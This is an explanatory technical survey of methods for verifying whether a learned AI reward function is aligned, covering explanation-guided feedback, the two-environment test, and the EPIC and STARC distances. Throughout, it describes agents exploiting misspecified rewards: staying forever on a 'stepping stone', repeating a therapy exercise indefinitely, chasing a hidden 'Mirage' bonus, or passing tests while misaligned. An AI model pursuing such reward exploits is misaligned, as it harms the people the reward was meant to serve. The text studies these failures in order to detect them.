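Comparisons only cover situations that somebody thought to compare. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses the example of a self-driving car that learned its reward function from ranked trajectories. In the data, drivers always stopped for people walking dogs, and no dog appeared alone. The tester wants the car to stop for people or dogs, but it may instead have learned to stop only for people, only for people with dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All four rules fit the data equally well.

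Their method, REVEALE, instead asks the agent to explain the reward at state s. The agent answers with the reward and a score for how much each feature contributed to it. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), by the same three researchers, gives an example involving a person with dogs. The reward is −0.1, and the scores are 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The tester can see from the low score for dogs that the car might not stop for a dog on its own, even though the query was about a familiar situation.

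The tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the tester can supply the correct scores. If that is too difficult, the agent draws another reward function from its probability distribution and explains the same state with that one, and the tester picks the better explanation. The agent then updates its distribution:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) · P(D | R) · P(R)

Here D is the original set of ranked trajectories and C is the feedback on explanations. For linear rewards, P(C | R) is zero if R would produce an explanation closer to a rejected one than to the one the tester preferred. The agent takes the most probable remaining reward function and explains itself again, repeating until every explanation passes.

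How much the tester learns depends on how the software computes the scores. One option is the gradient, which measures how quickly the reward changes as each feature changes. For a linear reward, the gradient is the weight vector, so a single correct explanation from the tester reveals all the weights. But a tester who could supply that explanation could also write down the reward function. Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. Mahmud and colleagues apply the halving theorem for random comparisons to these choices, but note that real explanations may not be random in the way the proof requires.

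Another option, the saliency map, keeps the size of the gradient but discards its sign. It can therefore show that lava matters to the agent, but not whether the agent values it positively or negatively.

The experiments used five small domains in which the training data was misleading or incomplete. In Lava Land, for example, the agent never encountered lava in training. More rankings of trajectories stopped helping after 128 in the domains with linear rewards and 1,024 in the others, because they kept covering the same situations. Mahmud and colleagues then added 64 choices between explanations in the linear domains and 256 in the others. These are the average rewards in new environments for four of the domains:

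| Domain | Ranked trajectories only | With gradient explanations | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Walk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Lava Land | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Route planning | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coin Rush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With gradients, the agents came close to the best possible reward in three of the four domains. In Dog Walk, the agent did much worse with saliency maps than with no explanations, because the maps marked dogs as important but couldn't show whether a dog was a reason to stop.

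Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, and recruiting people for 60 repetitions with at least 64 choices each would be hard. So the experiments show what accurate feedback can achieve, but not whether people can reliably spot a score of 0.15 that should be higher. In the 2024 paper, the researchers leave guarantees that allow for a tester's mistakes to future work.

They also claim that REVEALE, unlike the tests by Brown and colleagues, can repair a bad reward function as well as detect it, and can reveal errors in situations missing from the training data. The second claim is fair if the tester asks only about familiar trajectories. A preference question about a lone dog would also expose the error, but the tester would have to think to ask it.

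The repair loop stops when the reward function passes every test, so passing is no longer independent evidence of alignment. An auditor would need to hold back some states and ask about those at the end. REVEALE also requires access to a reward function that software can analyse, so it can't test an agent that only returns actions.

### Indifference or inattention

A person's data can also be ambiguous because the person was concentrating on only part of the task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. A standard learner infers that the distance doesn't matter.

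Merker and colleagues give each feature two numbers, a weight θ for how much the person cares about it and an attention level β for how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. The data depend only on the product βθ, so they can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about a feature (θ near 0) from one who wasn't paying attention to it (β near 0). Their method looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, compared with simulated trajectories in which the feature did or did not matter. The robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a prompt than after no guidance or after only watching the robot.

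A test built from the original demonstrations would miss the same features the robot missed. It would not cover the laptop, so an agent that knocked the laptop off the table could pass. The tester could use the same remedy and ask the person about neglected features before writing the test.

### Means mistaken for ends

A more fundamental problem remains even if the person is attentive and makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to argue that people's choices mix what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Common methods of reward learning don't separate the two. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues similarly,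 on philosophical grounds, that inverse reinforcement learning recovers the total value a person sees in an outcome and mislabels it as reward.

Marklund and colleagues use an environment with only three states to show how much damage this can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small probability p at each step of reaching a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward, M, and always leads back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

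With M = 20 and p = 1/15, an agent that always moves on takes an average of 17 steps per round, 15 in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy is to stay on the stepping stone forever, which earns −1 per step.

The stepping stone is unpleasant but valuable, because the goal is one step away. If value means how much more an agent can expect to collect from a state than from the common state, the numbers are:

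| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

Now a learner shows the person pairs of one-step clips that begin in the same state. From the common state, the agent either reaches the stepping stone or stays, and from the stepping stone, it either reaches the goal or stays. Marklund and colleagues assume that the person judges a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. The person therefore prefers the clip in which the agent moves on, almost always from the common state and 89% of the time from the stepping stone. The learner models the person as adding up only the rewards in each clip, so it attributes these preferences to the rewards of the states the agent reached. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant.

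An agent trained on this learned reward gets 16.8 per step if it stays on the stepping stone. A full round through the goal gives it an average of (16.8 + 18.9)/17, or 2.1 per step. So it stays on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible outcome for the person.

In this example, the agent gets stuck even if the learned reward is only about 13% value and 87% true reward. With M = 1,000 and p = 1/1,000, about 0.2% value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and p small enough.

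They expect the problem in any environment with highly rewarding states that the agent can't visit often and valuable but unrewarding states that it can visit often. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on people's choices between therapy transcripts. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a step towards a cure, so the learned function rewards it. But a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

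The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorems about the worst outcome cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also say their formal definition of the mixture is probably too restrictive for real settings. The evidence that this happens in practice is therefore weaker than readers might infer from the mathematics, though the ladder is a convincing case.

A test built from these comparisons can fail a perfectly aligned agent and pass the worst one. Suppose the tester uses the person's two answers as the answer key and puts the same questions to agents that judge clips by total reward, as the pipeline assumes. An agent with the person's true rewards ranks the stepping stone (−1) below the common state (0), so its answer to the first question doesn't match the person's and it fails. The agent that will stay on the stepping stone forever has learned rewards of 0, 16.8 and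 18.9, so it matches both answers and passes. The driving experiment with simulated humans could not have revealed this problem, because the program that answered the questions also judged clips by total reward.

The problem arises partly because the person and the agent are answering different questions. If the agents also considered what happens after the clip, the verdicts would reverse. The aligned agent would prefer moving on both times. The other agent would fail the second question because it would rather stay on the stepping stone than go to the goal, since leaving means a long wait in the common state.

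The tester could also choose clips for which the difference doesn't matter. In the delivery example, each trip ends when the parcel arrives, so the dispatcher has nothing later to take into account. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a related model of human choice agrees with total reward if both clips start in the same state, run to an end state, and involve no chance. But comparing whole runs takes a lot of work when they are long. Someone judging the AI therapist would have to compare entire courses of treatment.

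That related model assumes that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this with a car travelling fast near a brick wall. In one clip the car is heading for the wall, and in the other it escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The regret model also outperformed the total-reward model in the paper's experiments.

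Mistaking regret for reward may do less harm than mistaking value for reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. The learner gives each action a score, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. Staying on the stepping stone would score about −2.1 at every step, so the agent would have no reason to stay. According to Marklund and colleagues, the optimal policies stay the same if the learner gets these scores exactly right, but agents did poorly in experiments where the scores were only approximate. A tester who relies on people's comparisons therefore needs a model of how people make them as well as a record of what they chose.

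## One test for many environments

Roads open and close, so a delivery agent that passes a test on today's map may go wrong on tomorrow's. The exact tests cover only the environment they were written for. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build the test environments can verify approximate alignment with two queries. This covers every environment that has the same states and reward function, even if the actions, transition rule and starting states change. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of known features.

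### Similar rewards give similar returns

The result depends on a lemma. If a rational agent's reward R′ differs from the tester's reward R by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 at every state, the agent is ε-value aligned in every environment with those states and discount factor γ. The proof uses the same calculation that bounded the loss from slightly incomplete features. For any policy, the returns under R and R′ differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 × 1/(1 − γ) = ε/2. The agent's policy does at least as well under R′ as the tester's optimal policy, so under R its return is at most ε lower.

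The transition rule appears nowhere in this argument, which is why the lemma covers infinitely many environments at once.

The lemma compares numbers, so both reward functions have to be on the same scale. Brown and colleagues borrow a standard form from Amin and Singh, which gives the worst state 0 and the best state 1:

[R](s) = (R(s) − min R) / (max R − min R)

The normalisation formula in the published appendix has max R in the numerator, but the proof requires values from 0 to 1. If the tester's rewards for three states are −10, 2 and 10, the normalised rewards are 0, 0.6 and 1. The tolerance ε is also on the normalised scale, so ε = 1 corresponds to a loss of 20 in the tester's original units.

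Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment if and only if their normalised forms are equal. In a single environment, many differences that remain after normalisation don't change which policies are optimal. Some measures of distance between reward functions ignore these differences, but a test for all environments has to count them.

### Building the two environments

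In both test environments, the agent can never leave the tester's best state or worst state. In every other state, it can either stay where it is or gamble, which takes it to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. If the agent has more than two actions, the tester makes the extra ones duplicates of these two.

An agent that keeps staying in state s collects R′(s) at every step. If it gambles, it collects R′(s) once and from then on the reward of the state where it lands. So staying is at least as good as gambling exactly when

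R′(s) ≥ α · R′(best) + (1 − α) · R′(worst)

The tester chooses the odds α separately for each state. Let t = ε(1 − γ)/2, the gap that the lemma allows. The odds are [R](s) − t in one environment, slightly too low for the tester to prefer gambling, and [R](s) + t in the other, slightly too high for the tester to prefer staying. The tester raises any odds below 0 to 0 and lowers any above 1 to 1. An agent passes if it stays in every state of the low-odds environment and gambles in every state of the high-odds one.

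With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, t is 0.05, so the odds for the state worth 0.6 are 0.55 and 0.65. Staying there is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 to the tester. The gamble is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.55 at the low odds and 0.6 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.45 at the high odds. Here is how four agents do:

| Agent's rewards for the tester's worst, middle and best states | Odds of 0.55 | Odds of 0.65 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
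| 0, 0.62, 1 | stays | gambles | pass |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | gambles | gambles | fail |
| 0, 0.66, 1 | stays | stays | fail |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | stays | stays | fail |

The last agent has the tester's best and worst states the wrong way round. The test catches it even though neither question asks which of those two states it prefers. To see why this works in general, write M for the agent's reward in the tester's best state and m for its reward in the tester's worst state. If the agent passes, its two answers in state s show that

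α_low · M + (1 − α_low) · m ≤ R′(s) ≤ α_high · M + (1 − α_high) · m

Since α_high is larger than α_low, this is possible only if M ≥ m. We set aside the case M = m, in which the agent's reward would be the same everywhere. Then R′(s) is a weighted average of m and M, so the agent rates no state above the tester's best state or below the tester's worst. After normalising, M = 1 and m = 0, and the inequality becomes α_low ≤ [R′](s) ≤ α_high. The agent's normalised reward is therefore within t of the tester's at every state, and the result follows from the lemma. Brown and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer argument that covers three cases for the odds.

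### Checking a number is cheaper than finding it

Brown and colleagues adapted the gambles from Amin and Singh, who used them to learn an agent's reward from scratch. Amin and Singh's learner starts by finding the state the agent values most. In each environment, it pairs up the remaining candidates and lets the agent stay in its current state or move to that state's partner. This halves the candidates each time, so finding the best of 1,000 states takes ten environments, and finding the worst takes another ten.

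The learner then offers gambles between these two states and searches for the odds at which the agent is indifferent. If the agent's normalised reward for a state is 0.6, it stays when the odds are 0.5, gambles at 0.75, gambles at 0.625 and stays at 0.5625. After these four environments, the reward must lie between 0.5625 and 0.625, so the midpoint is within 0.05 of the truth. Each state can have its own odds, so the search runs in all of them at once. In total the learner needs 24 environments. In general, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of 1/ε, where ε is now the error in the reward itself.

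A verifier needs only two environments because it already has a candidate reward function. It knows which states should be best and worst and that the reward in between should be about 0.6, so it only has to check either side of that number. The agent that values the middle state at 0.5 fails at once, without the verifier learning its exact value. The verifier can also write both environments in advance and give them to every agent, while a learner has to choose each environment after seeing the previous answers.

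The saving is smaller if we count answers instead of environments. With 1,000 states, the learner makes about 2,000 pairwise comparisons to find the two extreme states and about 4,000 more in the search. The verifier asks two questions about each of the other 998 states, or 1,996 in total. It therefore needs about a third as many answers as the learner, compared with a twelfth as many environments.

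The effort needed to learn a reward also depends on how much each answer reveals. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study entropy-regularised agents, which get a bonus for keeping their choices random. Such an agent's action probabilities show how strongly it prefers one action to another. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. If a tester can read these probabilities, learning the reward may take no more environments than verifying it.

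Checking a candidate also has an advantage when nobody knows the transition rule and there are too many states to list. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that one can't then efficiently learn the full set of reward functions consistent with an expert's behaviour, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They therefore start from a single candidate reward r and estimate how far the expert's policy π falls short under it:

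J*(r) − J^π(r)

where J^π(r) is the expected return of π from the starting state and J*(r) is the best possible. In the linear case, the number of samples their algorithm needs to learn the transitions grows roughly with the square of the number of features, however many states there are.

Lazzati and colleagues present this as a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, but a tester can use it directly. If the tester treats the agent as the expert and their own reward as the candidate, the shortfall is the tester's loss. Because the shortfall is an average over starting states, it could be small even if the agent makes a mistake in a state it seldom starts from. It also gives no information about a second environment.

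### What two queries require

Each query here returns a whole policy, with an action for every state. On an 8-by-8 grid the two queries return 124 actions in total, and with continuous positions or speeds the list would be infinite. Asking about every state lets the tester catch problems that tests based on shared features could miss. For example, if a charging station is one of the states, the test will detect an agent with a large secret bonus for going there.

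One sampled action per state is enough, even if the agent sometimes acts at random. A rational agent never takes an action that is worse for it than another, so one action establishes the inequality for that state. Sampled actions could not verify exact alignment because an indifferent agent might later take the wrong route. This test allows a tolerance, and an agent that is indifferent at one of the tester's odds is still within it.

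The tester also has to control what every action does. This may be easy in a simulator, but nobody can arrange a city so that a van either stays at a junction for ever or has a 55% chance of being moved to the place with the highest reward. Amin and Singh call such control over an agent's environment unrealistic. The agent must also be able to work out its best policy under the new rules. There is no reason to expect a network trained to drive in one city to act sensibly when its actions have random outcomes like these, whatever it was trained to value. The test therefore suits agents that store a reward function and plan with it, or that can retrain on their own reward in each test environment.

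The theorem allows the discount factor γ to vary between environments, but the tolerance t depends on that factor. For a fixed ε of 1, t is 0.05 at γ = 0.9, 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.999. The agent that valued the middle state at 0.62 and passed would stay if offered a gamble with odds of 0.619, while the tester would gamble. By staying, the agent loses the tester 0.019 at every later step, or 0.17 in total at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the total is 1.88, which is more than the permitted loss.

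So a tester has to set the odds using the largest discount factor that the guarantee is meant to cover. If that factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, no positive tolerance is small enough. The problem is less severe if the tester cares about the loss as a share of the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ). If ε is always a tenth of that return, t stays at 0.05.

The theorem doesn't cover agents with a constant reward, which can give all the right answers and then do anything in the next environment. The proof normalises the agent's reward by dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values, which is zero for these agents. Amin and Singh explicitly exclude constant rewards from their own guarantee. If such an agent chose by tossing a coin, it would pass the three-state test a quarter of the time and would almost never pass a 1,000-state test. But an indifferent agent may have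 a habit, such as copying people, that gives it the right answers more often.

The six-cell grid can give a wrong result in two further ways. Its five white cells share the highest reward, so in the high-odds environment the "gamble" from one white cell is a certain move to another. An agent with the same reward as the tester may stay where it is and fail. The grid can also produce a false pass because its runs end. The tester's rewards of −1 for white and −3 for grey normalise to 1 and 0, and so do an agent's rewards of −1 and −2. This agent can pass at any tolerance, but from the top-right corner it goes through the grey cell and loses 0.415 in the tester's units. The tester can fix both problems by adding a "finished" state with reward 0, where the agent remains after the exit. The normalised reward for white is then 0.67 for the tester and 0.5 for the agent, and the test with ε = 1 distinguishes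 them.

Brown and colleagues prove that an agent that passes the test is ε-value aligned. They also say that the test determines whether an agent is aligned, but an agent that fails may be aligned too. The agents in the table that value the middle state at 0.5 and 0.66 both fail, yet neither can lose more than 1. They differ from the tester in one state, by at most 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The lemma also covers agents that overrate some states and underrate others, which can double the loss. With only one state in between, this makes the test twice as strict as it needs to be.

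### A list of known environments

Often the tester knows where the agent will work. A delivery company, for example, may have maps of the towns it serves and need the agent to work only there. For this case, Brown and colleagues suggest intersecting the aligned reward polytopes of the known environments, but they leave the details to future work. In practice, the tester stacks the matrices for all the environments, removes the redundant rows and tests every agent on the remaining rows.

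On the original map, an agent was aligned if avoiding a puddle was worth between 3 and 7 minutes to it. Suppose a second town has two crossings, with dry routes of 6 and 8 minutes, and the short route through a puddle still takes 2 minutes. The tester takes the dry route at the first crossing (a reward of −6 rather than −7) and the short route at the second (−7 rather than −8), so avoiding a puddle must be worth between 4 and 6 minutes to an aligned agent. These limits make the old ones redundant, so the combined test still has two questions. An agent that counts a puddle as 3.5 minutes passed on the original map but fails the combined test.

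As the tester adds maps, the range narrows toward the tester's own 5 minutes. An agent exactly aligned on every possible map would have to value a puddle at exactly 5 minutes, and no finite number of preference questions could establish that. The two-environment test avoids this problem by accepting a loss of ε.

Comparisons between bad trajectories look more useful in this setting. Choosing between a dry 20-minute trip and a 4-minute trip with four puddles was too strict a test for the original map, but it is the right test for a town where those are the only two routes.

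A similar result appears in work on teaching. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared four kinds of feedback a person could give a learner: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With five pieces of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights, because one demonstration implies many inequalities. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, because a teacher can rank any two trajectories, including ones that no good policy would follow.

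More feedback from one environment can't remove every ambiguity, so the algorithm that Larian and colleagues propose first picks environments that add inequalities the others lack, then picks feedback within them that uses little of the budget. On environments held back from teaching, the resulting rewards led to much smaller losses than rewards learned from the same budget spread evenly. A tester with thousands of maps could choose among them in the same way. The tester's own reward already determines every row, so the tester could make the whole selection before meeting any agent.

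A learner who doesn't know the agent's reward has to choose environments as the answers come in. In Amin and Singh's method, the learner picks from a fixed set, each time taking the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of possible rewards. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. Their experiments used mazes of 100 cells, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best result from a single maze misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5, half the reward of the best cell.

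If nobody can list the environments in advance, the remaining option is to correct the agent as it works. Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that does one task after another for a person, and count how often it surprises the person by doing worse than the person would have done. After each surprise, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. Limiting the number of surprises is a weaker goal than verification, because the agent makes its mistakes on real tasks.

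### Acting well without knowing the reward

All these tests assume the tester knows their own reward function. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask what can be learned when the reward is unknown. In their setting, a model produces several candidate responses to a prompt, each either good or bad, and a learner must pick a good one. The learner trains on prompts where somebody has marked the good candidates. The model doesn't need to be reliable, because if half of its responses are good, eight candidates will include a good one 99.6% of the time.

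The only assumption about the reward function is that it belongs to a known class of functions. Hanneke and colleagues measure how hard the class is to learn by its *alignment dimension*. This is the size d of the largest list of items, each a prompt with two responses, on which the class can produce every pattern of preferences. That is, however we choose a winner for each item, some function in the class labels all the winners good and all the losers bad. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed with a finite amount of data if and only if d is finite. With k candidates per prompt, an error rate of ε and a failure probability of δ, it needs at most about k²(d + log(1/δ))/ε training prompts, ignoring some logarithmic factors.

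Their learner learns to tell which of two responses is the good one, compares all the candidates in pairs and picks the one with the most wins. It never estimates the reward of a response, which can make learning much easier. In one of their examples, every prompt has a cautious response, which is always good, and a bold response, which may be good or bad. There are infinitely many prompts, and whether the bold response is good on one doesn't help predict whether it is good on another, so no finite amount of data reveals the reward function. But the alignment dimension is 0, because a bold response never beats a cautious one. The learner needs no training to pick the cautious response if there is one. If every candidate is bold, the bold response must be good, since at least one candidate almost certainly is. A system that first learned a reward function could wrongly rate the bold response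 as good on a new prompt and choose it.

Hanneke and colleagues study how to choose responses, but an auditor has the harder task of grading an agent's choices. If the agent gives the bold response to a new prompt, an auditor who has only learned to choose well can't tell whether that response was good. Failing every agent that gives the bold response would keep out bad agents, but it would also fail agents whose bold responses are always good.

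## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

The tests so far end in a pass or a fail. A tester who can evaluate both their own reward function and the agent's can instead measure the distance between them and work out how much they could lose if the agent optimises its own. The lemma behind the two-environment test offers a simple way to do this, using the largest gap between the two functions at any state to bound the loss. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance designed to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour.

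Researchers usually judge a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching how the agent behaves. This takes a lot of compute, and if the agent does badly, the training may be at fault rather than the reward function. Good behavior can also hide errors in the reward function. Suppose a person ranks three places A > B > C, but the agent has learned A > C > B. The agent goes to A, as the person would want, so the error doesn't show until A closes and the agent goes to C instead of B.

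### Why subtracting the numbers misleads

Let the tester's reward be 2 for arriving at A, 1 for B and 0 for C. At each step the agent can move to any of the three places or stay where it is, and γ is 0.9. Rewards now belong to moves instead of states, so they can depend on where the agent came from.

Multiplying the tester's rewards by 100 changes some of them by 198 but doesn't change any preferences. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two reward functions that never differ by more than 0.04 but rank all policies in opposite orders.

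Potential-based shaping can also change the numbers without changing the optimal policies. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run that starts in s₀ and never ends, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), because every later potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The agent can't change where it started, so shaping gives it no reason to act differently in any environment. Gleave and colleagues credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who also showed that any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward function and environment. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all potentials are equal.

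If A has a potential of 10 and the other places have 0, the tester's rewards become:

| Move from | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −9 | −10 |
| B | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving A for B and coming back for the 11 earns −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9, while staying at A for two steps earns 1.9. The difference is 1, the same as under the original rewards.

Subtracting Φ(s) makes this safe. The learned reward that Marklund and colleagues analyse lacks this subtraction, so the agent gains by staying on the stepping stone. With the odds used earlier (p = 1/15), a reward function equal to pure value has this effect whenever the goal's reward exceeds about 1.08.

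### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues call their measure the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The tester computes it in three steps.

1. Remove the shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for moving from s to a random place, and m the average of m(s) over all places. Replace each reward by R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm. (In general, rewards also depend on actions, and the tester chooses the distributions to average over.)
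2. Choose a coverage distribution, which says how much each move counts, and compute the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores scale.
3. Convert it to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

In the shaped table, m(A) is −6, m(B) and m(C) are 4, and m is 2/3. The reward for moving from B to A becomes 11 + 0.9 × (−6) − 4 − 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The same calculation for the other moves gives 1 for every move to A, 0 for every move to B and −1 for every move to C. The tester's original rewards give the same numbers, so the distance is 0.

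The agent that ranks C above B has rewards of 2, 0 and 1, which become 1, −1 and 0. If all nine moves count equally, the average product with the tester's 1, 0 and −1 is 1/3, and each set has a variance of 2/3. The correlation is therefore 0.5, and the distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5. As *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, the first step makes no difference when rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, so a plain correlation would be enough here.

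| Compared with the tester's rewards | Root-mean-square difference | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 6.35 | 0 |
| B and C swapped | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| All signs reversed | 2.58 | 1 |

Plain subtraction makes the harmless reward function look like the worst of the three.

### From a distance to a loss

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent with an optimal policy for its own reward function loses the tester at most

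16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the tester's rewards. K compares the coverage distribution with the optimal policies for the two reward functions. If one of those policies makes some move with certainty, and that move has a weight of 1/9 in the coverage distribution, K is at least 9.

The bound holds under any transition rule for which K is large enough, but it can be very loose. In the example, if ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the rewards (1.29), the bound on the loss is about 930, although no policy can lose more than 20. To guarantee a loss below 1, the distance would have to be under about 0.0005. Like the shortfall that Lazzati and colleagues estimate, this loss is only an average over starting states.

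In practice, the distance can be more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions in a simulated maze, measured their distance from the true reward, and then trained agents on them in a maze with the wall in a different place. They repeated the measurement with moves from random actions, an expert, and a mixture of both. Training on the true reward gave a return of −6.6, where closer to zero is better.

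| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return in new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

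For the four learned reward functions, a low distance went with a good return whichever moves the researchers used. The researchers could not have predicted these results by watching agents in the old maze, because agents trained there would have run into the new wall.

Mirage is a reward function that the researchers designed to be misleading. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Neither the expert nor the random agent goes there often, so under those two distributions Mirage looks better than any learned reward. It resembles the charging-station bonus that a test on shared features missed. The mixture covered the spot only because its agents happened to travel far enough. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible moves. Samples that cover too few moves also distort the averages in the first step,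 and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that EPIC does poorly for this reason.

### Distances tied to one environment

A large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large loss. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance measure could imply this in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward on average, so there is no loss even when the two reward functions are opposites.

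Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, get round this by fixing the environment. That allows them to discard more than shaping. The reward for an impossible move can't matter, and if an action has a random outcome, only its average reward matters. One way to discard all of this is to replace the reward for action a in state s by

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the state value of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result says how much better or worse the action is than that policy's average. The tester then divides each reward function by its size and measures the distance between the two. STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances because the tester can choose among several ways of doing each step.

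Let J(π) be a policy's return under the tester's reward function, and let "range" be the gap between the best and worst returns possible. For any STARC distance d there are positive constants U and L such that:

- whenever the agent's reward function ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × range × d
- for some such pair of policies, J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L × range × d

The upper bound means that a small distance is enough for safety. It covers every policy change that increases the agent's reward, so it also applies to an agent that has only partly optimised its reward. A large distance indicates a real conflict, because the lower bound means that some change that increases the agent's reward greatly lowers the tester's.

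Skalse and colleagues object that the EPIC bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards instead of with the achievable return. In the example of the three places, if the tester starts from the shaped version of their own rewards, ‖R‖ rises from 1.29 to 6.88 and the bound becomes five times looser, although nobody's preferences have changed. EPIC can also give a positive distance between two reward functions that rank all policies identically, for example if they differ only on an impossible move, whereas a STARC distance is zero exactly when the rankings agree.

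Gleave and colleagues counted impossible moves on purpose, because those moves may become possible when the agent is used in a different environment. A tester who knows the environment gets a tighter answer from STARC, but has to recompute it for each new environment.

Even with a known environment, a large STARC distance doesn't prove that the agent is misaligned. The agent that swaps B and C prefers "always go to C" to "always go to B", and acting on that preference would lower the tester's reward by half its range. But while A is open, the agent goes there instead, so the tester loses no reward.

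In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues measured how well each distance correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD (an earlier distance that uses the transition rule but has no proven bound), and 0.86 for the comparable STARC distance. In a simulated robot arm with continuous positions, they could only estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose actual distance is 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed one. These estimates are in the right order, which Skalse and colleagues consider enough for ranking reward functions. But a tester who used them to calculate the upper bound on loss would get a figure that is much too high.

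### Small average error, large loss

A reward function can be nearly right on average and still be dangerous to optimise. Suppose a language model answers a prompt with one of 1,000 equally likely responses, whose true rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. A reward model trained to predict those rewards gets 999 of them exactly right but scores the worst response just above the best. An agent that maximises this reward model always gives the worst response, even though the reward model has a mean squared error of about 0.001, ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, and has an EPIC distance of about 0.05 from the true reward function.

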